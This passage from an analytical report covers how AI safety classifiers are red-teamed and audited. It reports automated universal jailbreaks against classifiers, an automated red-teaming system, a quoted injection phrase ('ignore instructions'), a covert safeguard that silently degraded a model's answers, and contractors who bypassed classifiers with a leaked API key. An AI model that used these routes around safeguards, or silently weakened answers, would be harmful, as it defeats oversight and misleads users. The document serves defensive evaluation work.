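Dividing both by 198 gives rates per thousand attempts, so the true rate for the production system could plausibly be anywhere from one vulnerability in about 36,000 attempts to one in nearly 8 million.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It may well be, but all four intervals overlap. If the production system were only as robust as the older pair, and red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, the production system would have at most one of them about 15% of the time.

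There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are an improvement. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If all the designs were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur between 4% and 5% of the time. The counts provide almost no evidence about how the three newer systems rank against each other.

More testing of the same kind would settle the question slowly. A tester would need about 2.6 million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new system has half the older pair's rate.

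Discovery times don't help much either. Cunningham and colleagues report that the production system had the longest minimum discovery time of any system, but that minimum is the 30 hours it took to find the system's only high-risk vulnerability. The shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if all the vulnerabilities are equally hard to find. If times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the shortest of 13 would average 2.3 hours.

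A low rate also gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers only have to find a universal jailbreak once. If the production system's true rate is 0.0051 per thousand, half a million attempts would yield about 2.5 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be about 92% (1 − e^(−2.5)).

### Why attempts are not independent draws

The intervals understate the uncertainty because attempts are not independent. A red-teamer whose attempt fails changes something and tries again, so thousands of attempts may test a single idea. Participants made about 198,000 attempts on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. At that speed, many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones or came from scripts.

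Successes also cluster, because someone who finds one vulnerability can often turn it into several. Suppose the 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair came from only five separate ideas. The 95% interval would then be based on a count of five instead of 13, and would widen to between 0.006 and 0.044 per thousand. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many ideas or people produced the vulnerabilities they counted, so nobody else can make this correction properly.

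Attackers also carry experience from one test to the next. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* says that the 2025 bounty started with researchers from the previous year's programme and promised feedback to selected participants. Later systems may therefore have faced better-prepared attackers, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. But Cunningham's team changed the questions and payments before testing the cascade, and the four systems did not all guard the same model.

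Tests of the cascade also show that relying on one group of testers can make a system look stronger than it is. In 569,000 attempts, no participant in the bounty found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail to count. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

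### Attacks beyond the bounties

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, using no feedback from the classifiers except whether they blocked each attempt.

The attack used about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and cost a few hundred dollars in each case. The 660,000 queries are more than three times the number of attempts in the entire bounty on Anthropic's production system, so a bounty of that size could easily miss such a weakness.

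Most attackers could not have carried out this attack in early 2026. UK AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. UK AISI also ran the attack on OpenAI's classifier from accounts that were exempt from bans, whereas an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. The result is therefore strong evidence about the classifier as a sole gatekeeper, but weaker evidence about a product that also monitors accounts. Both companies have since added defences against the attack.

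### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

Defenders have sometimes taken comfort in the "jailbreak tax", the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes in the model it unlocks. In Cunningham's test, jailbreaking lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in another. The lower score is only about 7 points above the 25% expected from guessing on these four-option questions.

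*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) reported that the strongest known attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts past the classifiers on three Claude models while reducing the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

As a share of original accuracy, Opus 4 lost 56% and 34% under Cunningham's attacks. Zhu and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks and found that the loss shrinks as models improve. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost an average of 33.1%. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible.

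The choice of benchmark explains part of the contrast. Averaged over the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly needs recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that following a complicated jailbreak uses up some of the capacity a model needs for long reasoning, but they did not test this.

The study may understate the loss of performance an attacker would face. The team tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and counted only the best result, which they could identify because they had the correct answers. An attacker without an answer key might choose a worse one. The benchmarks were also all multiple choice. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average, so the loss may still matter for long projects.

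The evasion figures come from only 25 prompts, and evading the classifier on all 25 is consistent with a true evasion rate as low as about 86%. Most of the other jailbreaks got almost nothing past the latest classifier, regardless of their effect on the model's accuracy. But a sole gatekeeper has to withstand the strongest attack, and for that one Zhu and colleagues found no trade-off between getting past the classifier and preserving the model's ability. They recommend that safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable, which seems right given the trend.

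### Automated red-teaming against human testers

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had built a red-teaming method that outperformed the hundreds of participants in its bounties, a goal it had set itself to reach by January 2027. It compared the automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, and the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the participants took weeks to months.

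Anthropic later named the system Anvil. The results from human testers that 智东西 reports would have looked reassuring on their own. In one bounty on a biology classifier, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, plus weaker ones for three others. In a separate test of hacking safeguards, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

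The comparison is impressive, but Anthropic built the attacker, chose the test and graded the results. Anvil may also have had better feedback than the bounty participants. Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifier's scores, which implies that Anvil has them. The participants presumably saw only whether the classifier blocked them. If so, the two sides differ in attacker tier as well as in being machine or human.

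Part of the cybersecurity comparison depends on what counts as a success. The outside experts attempted 22 of 24 combinations of tasks and models and reported breaking 11. Anthropic excluded nine of those successes because it found that they had relied on help from other models with weaker safeguards or none. Under the same rule, Anvil broke all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each. The rule makes sense for measuring the classifier, but a real attacker could use a second model.

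People still found strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of attacks from people and from Anvil into 54 types of strategy. Both had found 30 of these, only people had found 18, and only Anvil had found six. The strategies unique to people were less effective on average, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's. But a company that replaced its bounty with Anvil would have missed a third of the known types, and retraining the classifier could make a weak strategy more important.

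Outsiders would find it hard to run Anvil on a public version of Claude. When Anthropic left the normal safeguards on for the attacking model, those safeguards stopped as many as 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An attacker would need a comparable model without such safeguards. Anvil also worked better with stronger underlying models, so a good test result becomes less reassuring as capable unguarded models become available.

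Anvil's most informative result may be how many more messages an attack takes when the target's safeguards are on. Most hacking tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on, and the largest increase was 28-fold. The attacker still completed the great majority of the tasks against a guarded Opus 5. The safeguards mainly delayed an attacker this good, and a delay is much more useful if someone is watching the account.

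### Safety classifiers against general models used as judges

Builders who find trained classifiers too easy to fool might use a strong general-purpose model as the judge instead. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches in October 2026. They tested Jev, five general models including GPT-6 Astra, and two trained classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Every system received the same 100 cases per condition, and there were 50 attack variants.

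No kind of system was consistently the most robust. When the systems screened harmful requests, one simple wording change reversed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks but only 9% of Jev's. Li and colleagues point out that letting the altered requests through was not necessarily a mistake, because the change also made them less harmful.

Jev caught only 62% of phishing emails before any attack, while three general models from the GLM family caught 77% to 81%. Adding forged information to the input then made Jev miss between 19% and 29% of the emails it had caught, although similar forgeries had never worked when Jev was screening harmful requests. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev does well when it can check a clear rule and worse when it has to weigh many cues.

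In the study's largest failure, one added statement made Llama Guard 3, a trained classifier, miss 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. Phishing emails differ from the chatbot exchanges that Llama Guard was trained on, so this doesn't show that it would fail as badly in normal use. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2 flag more attacks in another task, so a builder can't assume that an attack on one classifier will have the same effect on another.

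Only part of the study used attacks that adapted to the judge. An adaptive search got 5 of 50 requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that Li and colleagues say could be chance. The search ran about eight times faster against Jev, which answers in 0.7 seconds, compared with 4 to 24 seconds for the general models. Fast answers help users but also let an attacker make more attempts per hour, unless the product limits the number of attempts.

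Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models. Li and colleagues tested each system in its default configuration, not at the same flag rate. Their results are a good reason to test a general model before trusting it as a judge, but they don't show which approach is better for weapons content.

### What a tester should publish

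A success rate needs the number of attempts and the attacker's costs beside it. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models, one of which complies with a harmful request at once while the other gives in on the tenth try. A test that allows ten tries scores both as 100% unsafe. They propose plotting the share of attacks that have succeeded against the computing used so far:

R(n) = (attacks that succeed within n tries) / (all attacks)

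C(50%) = the average computing used per attack at the smallest n for which R(n) reaches 50%

The experiments tested models' own refusals, but the method would work for classifiers too. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen2.5 models multiplied C(50%), a measure of the resources an attack requires, by 20 for an attack that needs the model's weights. It multiplied C(50%) by only 2.8 for a low-resource attack based on ready-made templates, which still succeeded 94% of the time within ten tries. Averaging over both attacks would hide the result for the template attack, which is the one a real attacker would choose.

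The tester should publish the same curve with the classifier on and off, so that readers can see how much work it adds for attackers. The report should give the skill and time the attackers needed as well as their computing costs, because UK AISI's attack was cheap to run but took months to develop.

Testers should report a confidence interval with every count, even when the count is zero. If they find nothing in 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.015 per thousand, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. They should also report how many people took part, how many separate ideas they tried, and how many of the successes were variations on one idea. Publishing the scores for every question would let readers see attacks that narrowly missed the cutoff.

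Readers also need to know which tier of attacker the test represents, whether accounts could be banned, and what happened in tests outside the main programme. The finding that experts broke the cascade should appear next to the bounty result, so that people deciding whether to rely on the system will see it. Those people may include governments, as the export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

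The report should identify the exact version of the classifier and the model it guarded, and give the classifier's flag rate on ordinary traffic. The attack can stay private. For example, UK AISI published its success rates, query counts and costs but withheld the attack text, the code and some details of the algorithm.

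## Auditing for criteria that nobody listed

Attacks on a classifier reveal harmful content that it lets through, but much less about the criteria it uses. An unlisted criterion is one that is missing from the policy users can read. A company may withhold a criterion on purpose, or the classifier may pick one up by accident in training, such as a trigger word, a topic or a dialect. A user whose request fails usually can't tell a secret rule from a mistake. A company can fix a withheld criterion by disclosing it, but fixing an accidental one usually requires retraining.

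### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The clearest public example of a withheld criterion concerns AI research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it announced that classifiers would send requests on three subjects to Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's output). Users would see a notice each time. Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard, against "frontier LLM development", which included building the infrastructure to train large models and designing AI chips.

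Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted the original passage, which said the safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and applying a small set of extra trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

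Anyone who read the system card closely could learn that the safeguard existed, but no user could tell whether it had weakened a particular answer. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that an outcry began within hours. On June 10 Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal.

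Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card on June 11 and noted the change in a changelog, but the current version no longer contains the original wording. An auditor should therefore save a dated copy of every policy document before starting.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason for the restriction was that other developers might use Claude to build equally dangerous systems sooner, without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical barrier would also work on people who ignore the terms. After the reversal, a spokesperson added that the company did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

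Anthropic hid the safeguard to save time. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It said an invisible one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because a hidden safeguard doesn't give attackers the yes-or-no feedback that UK AISI's automated attack relied on. Anthropic also warned that the visible version might cause more false positives, but it called the original decision "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

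Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for other subjects. Understanding AI reported that others worried academics could no longer benchmark the model properly.

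Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of the system card, called the restriction legitimate even if the motive was partly competitive, but described Anthropic's first implementation of it as a serious mistake.

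The objection to secrecy is stronger because it holds even if the restriction was justified. Suppose the safeguard wrongly flags a student testing a new training method, and the weakened answer implements the method poorly. The student may conclude that the method doesn't work. With a visible fallback, the student would know to check the code or try another model. Users also can't report false positives they don't notice, so nobody outside Anthropic could have checked its claim that there would be very few.

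### Guarantees about what happens at inference time

Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude itself, separate from the classifier's, that describes how the model should behave. It says that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the hidden safeguard plausibly violated this commitment without any change to the model's training aims. The safeguard acted at inference time, while the model was producing an answer. Users therefore can't infer much about what they will receive from a company's promise about training if other software can alter the model on selected requests.

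Forethought, a research organisation, proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or degrade answers only under certain conditions. An employee who discovered such an intervention would then have good grounds to blow the whistle. Companies could also replace their model specifications with "system specs" that cover everything between the user's request and the answer.

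The pledge would need a standard for how prominent a disclosure has to be, and Forethought includes one. Without it, Anthropic could have argued that it kept the pledge, since it disclosed the safeguard in the system card.

Forethought worries less about this safeguard than about other uses of the same technique. A company could make a model less honest on sensitive questions, or change its answers only for members of one political party, and governments could pressure companies to do so. Forethought gives no evidence that any company has done this. It also admits that a pledge offers rather weak protection, and wants outside verification to follow.

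Such a pledge weakens security only slightly. A company can say which subjects it restricts and what happens to flagged requests without publishing the exact boundary or the detection method. Attackers would learn that a barrier exists, but the Fable 5 system card had already disclosed that.

### Criteria learned by accident

A classifier can accidentally learn a criterion that nobody at the company knows about. The best-known early evidence comes from toxicity classifiers. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that surface markers of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech in these systems than markers of white-aligned English did. Lopsided training data can also create hidden criteria. In one collection of hateful tweets, a single author had written 90% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning that author's habits.

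Commercial services had similar problems years later. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on words for social groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that argued against hate speech or used reclaimed slurs, and missed too much hate speech that used coded language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

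The most detailed recent audit, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), covers filters for image generators. It used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, producing 23,080 pairs. The table shows results for the open-source filter NSFW-T on harmless prompts and for OpenAI's moderation API on harmful ones.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI's API |
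|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

In some dialects, NSFW-T wrongly flagged far more harmless prompts, while OpenAI's API missed more harmful ones. An audit that tested only harmless text would have missed the API's problem, because its false-positive rate hardly changed. In a smaller test outside English, the API caught 31.9% of harmful prompts in standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian.

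Kim and colleagues also retrained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T. With only standard English in the training data, its false-positive rates on the dialects differed from the rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training data was in dialect, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. This is encouraging, but the test was probably too easy, because the harmful prompts came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions. The filter may partly have learned to tell the two sources apart. Fomin found the same shortcut in linear probes, and it would fit the fact that almost all the retrained versions scored above 99%.

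Trigger words cause similar problems in guard models that detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads). *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that most such models relied on certain keywords and flagged harmless text that contained them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) explains that defences learn this in training because the attacks in their training data often contain phrases such as "ignore instructions", while few harmless examples use similar wording. The attacks also tend to come at the end of the input and involve security tasks, so a model can learn to treat position and subject as signs of an attack. It then blocks a harmless request to "authenticate user" and misses an attack that is worded unusually.

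The protected model can have its own biases. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) gives the example of a model that refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, matched human preferences 4% less often on average for African American Language. An auditor therefore has to establish whether a refusal came from the classifier or the model.

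None of these studies tested a classifier for weapons content. Such classifiers flag far less traffic than NSFW-T does, so the gaps may be much smaller in absolute terms, but the causes could be the same. For example, if the generated training data contain hardly any harmless chemistry questions in Jamaican English, training won't correct a classifier that scores them too high.

### Turning the policy into testable statements

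An audit starts by rewriting the written policy as statements that a test could prove wrong. For the chemical-weapons classifier that Sharma and colleagues describe, these could include:

- The classifier allows questions about purifying natural gas.
- The classifier blocks requests for help with evading a chemical supplier's checks.
- The decision does not change if the user writes in Indian English, mentions a religion or makes spelling mistakes.

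Policies rarely contain anything like the last statement, so the auditor has to add such statements, drawing on complaints, earlier research and guesses about the training data. The auditor will find some by examining the steps between the constitution and the finished classifier, since each step can change what the classifier blocks.

A language model can suggest further candidates. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The method then uses statistical tests to select the patterns that are associated with a particular label, and repeats the tests on held-out data.

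On a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, this method found ten patterns. Six contained words for social groups, and together they covered all of the eight groups the dataset's creators had marked by hand except "male" and "female". The method also found patterns that few people would have thought to test, such as interjections and how often a comment uses "you". But it can find only patterns that a short program can express, so it would miss a shortcut based on tone or general subject.

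### Building matched pairs

The auditor next writes pairs of texts that differ in only one feature, such as a chemistry question in standard English and the same question in Singaporean English. If the classifier blocks only one of them, the feature probably caused the difference. Comparing separate collections of questions in standard and Singaporean English would give much weaker evidence, because the people who wrote them may have asked about different things.

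Changing only one feature of a prompt is hard. In one of the pairs Kim and colleagues publish, a boy's "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard becomes "a sick jump trick and stuff" in the African American English version, and NSFW-T's score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. The word "sick" may account for some of the increase. The team checked the meaning by having another model translate the prompts back, but no native speakers wrote or verified them. An auditor should have speakers of the dialect write the second version and have other people judge whether the two versions mean the same thing.

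A control group of pairs can rule out the simpler explanation that the classifier reacts to any unfamiliar text. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a separate language model's numerical representation of the text shifted as much as it had for the dialect version. The typos changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate by less than half a percentage point, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points.

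The pairs should include both harmful and harmless texts, many of them close to the boundary. If a classifier blocks 0.05% of ordinary traffic, 2,000 ordinary questions would produce about one block, which is too few to compare. Auditing is easier with access to scores, because auditors can measure how far a feature moves the score even when neither version reaches the threshold.

### Counting the changed decisions

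Suppose that an auditor tests 2,000 pairs of borderline but harmless questions. In 60 pairs the classifier blocks only the dialect version, and in 20 it blocks only the standard one. It treats both versions the same way in the other 1,920. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired decisions, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

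Here b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction. If dialect made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, so about 40 would go each way. A statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, so chance is a very poor explanation. An exact calculation of the coin-toss odds is better when few decisions change, and Kim and colleagues switch to it below 25 changes.

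The classifier blocked the dialect version 40 more times than its counterpart in 2,000 pairs of borderline questions, a difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 2.9 points). The difference would be much smaller on ordinary traffic, but people who often ask about sensitive subjects in that dialect would still notice it.

The auditor should also report the total number of changed decisions. If the split had been 40 to 40, the statistic would be zero, even though the classifier would have changed its decision on 80 questions because of a feature that should not matter. Some of these changes may be due to randomness, which the auditor can measure by submitting each text twice.

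Testing many features produces false alarms. With 100 harmless features and a 5% cutoff, about five would look significant by chance. A simple correction divides the cutoff by the number of features, which raises the required statistic from 3.84 to about 12.1. The dialect result would still be significant. Auditors should also report each group separately, because an average over all five dialects would combine the 28-point increase for Chicano English with the 8-point decrease for Jamaican English.

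### Sampling blocked and passed traffic

Matched pairs can test only the criteria that someone has thought of. To find others, the auditor needs a random sample of real exchanges that the classifier blocked. Two reviewers independently name the part of the policy that each block falls under, and any block they can't place may point to an unlisted criterion. If such a criterion causes 1% of all blocks, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

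A classifier may block a harmless request because it falls within the safety margin that Anthropic sets on purpose, so the block alone doesn't prove that the classifier learned a criterion by accident. A blocked question about vaccines may fall within that margin, as many of Fable 5's biology false positives did, but a blocked question about medieval poetry almost certainly doesn't.

The auditor also needs a sample of traffic that passed, partly to find harmful answers and partly because a hidden safeguard may leave no record of a block. Rare criteria require large samples. If a criterion affects 0.03% of traffic, the chance of missing it in n random queries is 0.9997 to the power n. For a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, n has to satisfy

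1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n = 0.95, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) ≈ 9,984

or roughly 10,000 queries.

This calculation assumes a random sample of all traffic, which only the company can provide. Anthropic expected the Fable 5 safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so 10,000 queries from one ordinary customer would probably not have triggered it. An auditor who recruited organisations at random would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one affected organisation.

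Even a brief disclosure of the restricted subjects greatly reduces the number of questions an audit needs. If the safeguard acted on 30% of questions about training infrastructure, an auditor who knew to ask about that subject would need only nine questions for a 95% chance of triggering it.

### Looking inside the classifier

An auditor with access to the classifier's training data can search it for patterns that go with a "harmful" label, but the classifier may not use these patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava studied two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, one pattern of words such as "always" and "never" raised the odds of a particular label tenfold, but neither model relied on it. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, one model used nine and the other used six.

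Ravuru and Srivastava test whether a classifier uses a pattern by having a language model remove the pattern from a text while preserving the meaning, and measuring how far the classifier's score moves. In a manual check of 100 edited texts, 94 still deserved their original label. When several patterns occurred in one text, the editing model usually removed them together, so the measured effect can overstate the importance of each.

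The auditor can also inspect a linear probe's weights and use Fomin's retention score to find shortcuts. Larger classifiers are harder to read this way, so removing a feature and rescoring the text is usually the better test for them.

### Comparing the results with the written policy

The auditor checks whether each criterion that the tests confirm is in the published policy and, if not, whether it is in an internal document. If it appears only in internal documents, the company has withheld it and should either publish it or explain to the auditor why it can't. A criterion that appears in neither place is probably accidental. Checking the documents is the only reliable way to tell withheld criteria from accidental ones, since a secret instruction or lopsided training data could produce the same pattern of blocks.

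The proper fix for an accidental criterion is to retrain the classifier, because adding the criterion to the policy would only make the mistake official. The auditor should then repeat the tests and include harmful text, since retraining can make the classifier miss more of it. One of the retraining methods that Ravuru and Srivastava tried produced fewer false alarms on harmless comments about each of eight social groups than the same method using simpler patterns, but it also missed more of the toxic comments about each group. A classifier that has learned to ignore the word "Muslim" may miss more of the abuse directed at Muslims.

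### Why silent degradation is harder to detect

A single unexplained refusal shows that something blocked the request, but models give poor answers for many reasons, so a single poor answer is very weak evidence of interference. The auditor has to compare many answers with what the model would have produced without interference.

Suppose a model normally completes 70% of a set of programming tasks, and a hidden safeguard lowers this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 360 answers with the safeguard active and 360 without it. If the safeguard acts on 0.03% of traffic and the tester doesn't know which subject triggers it, collecting 360 affected answers at random would take about 1.2 million queries, and somebody would have to grade the answers. Finding one visible refusal would take 10,000 queries.

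Outsiders may have no unaffected answers to compare against, since only vetted partners could use Mythos 5. A tester could instead present the same programming task as part of training a frontier model and as part of weather forecasting. Consistently worse answers in the frontier-model setting would suggest a hidden safeguard, but the task might just be harder for the model in that setting.

Crude interventions may be easy to notice. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the Fable 5 safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs of distress. A user might have noticed the prototypes' failures, but with a more polished safeguard, the model would presumably seem not very good at the task.

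Hiding the safeguard may also have worked less well against its intended targets than against ordinary users. A rival AI company would have the resources to grade 720 answers and some idea which subject to test, while a graduate student couldn't easily do this. Secrecy still has some value because it denies the rival a quick yes-or-no signal for an automated attack, but it mostly burdens people who have no plan to evade anything.

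### What access an outside auditor needs

An auditor can use an ordinary account to test visible decisions with matched pairs, if the company permits the research and doesn't ban the auditor for sending borderline questions. Other parts of the audit require more than an ordinary account.

| Access | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether a feature changes visible decisions |
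| Scores from a fixed version of the classifier | How much a feature matters, even below the threshold |
| The same model with safeguards switched off | Whether a hidden safeguard makes answers worse |
| Random traffic and logs of every intervention | How often each criterion applies, and to whom |
| Weights, training data and internal policies | Where a criterion came from and whether it was deliberate |

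An experiment described in Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* provides some evidence that the last kind of access matters. Researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only send queries failed. One failed team is not much evidence, and a hidden goal in a chatbot is different from a stray criterion in a classifier. But the result fits the sample sizes above, since a team that can only send queries has to guess roughly what it is looking for.

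The Fable 5 safeguard altered the model's prompt or activations after detecting a request, so even full access to the classifier would not have been enough to audit it. An auditor would have needed the code and settings that determine what happens to each request, including any that apply only to certain accounts. Auditors should also send some test queries from accounts the company doesn't recognise, in case it treats known testers differently.

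Companies have good reasons to limit this access, because traffic contains private conversations and a classifier's weights would help attackers. Auditors can work on the company's computers and see traffic with names removed. They can also publish which criteria they found without publishing the text that triggered them. Anthropic has already given government testers some of the access in the table, so at least that access is practical.

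An audit also goes out of date when the company retrains the classifier or changes its settings. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that evidence of whether models follow their published specifications is often patchy, and proposes that developers report on adherence regularly after release. A similar report for a classifier could give the results of the same matched pairs on every new version and list each criterion that had appeared or disappeared. An outside auditor should keep some of the pairs secret, so that the company can't fix a bias only on the pairs it has seen.

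## Keeping the classifier switched on and responding when it fails

Red-teaming and audits of the classifier's decisions will reveal little about a coverage gap, which is traffic that never reaches the classifier. Anthropic's classifiers for guarding against biological weapons had such a gap for eleven months.

### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

Anthropic hires contractors through outside vendors to provide human feedback on its models. It first deployed biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any of the contractors' traffic. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a full account.

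The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received nothing, and the only way to find a harmful exchange was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It adds in a footnote that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

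Anthropic was much more careful about the exemptions it knew about. Its February 2026 risk report describes vetting customers by hand before exempting them from the classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting US government staff with security clearances. The accidental exemption covered five times as many people as the largest commercial one.

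After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

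That conclusion is probably right, but the review is weaker evidence for it than its numbers make it seem. A malicious contractor with a red-teaming job could have explained questions about pathogens as part of the job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. Sonnet 5 may also have missed harmful transcripts, and if it was given only what people typed, it had the weaknesses of any input classifier.

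The argument about short conversations depends on how an attacker would use the model. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one conversation could help a lot if the attacker is stuck on just one or two steps. Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had no confident view on this.

The gap was still open when Anthropic published its February report, in which it rated the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon as very low. Anthropic now says that the risk at the time was low, one step higher, and that it had not considered the feedback platforms in the report. It also thinks it more likely that there are other gaps it doesn't know about. thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that someone who claimed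 to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

In a separate incident, a few contractors did get around the classifiers by exploiting a flaw in a vendor's data platform to obtain an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but by then the route had been open for several weeks.

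### Checks that would have found the gap

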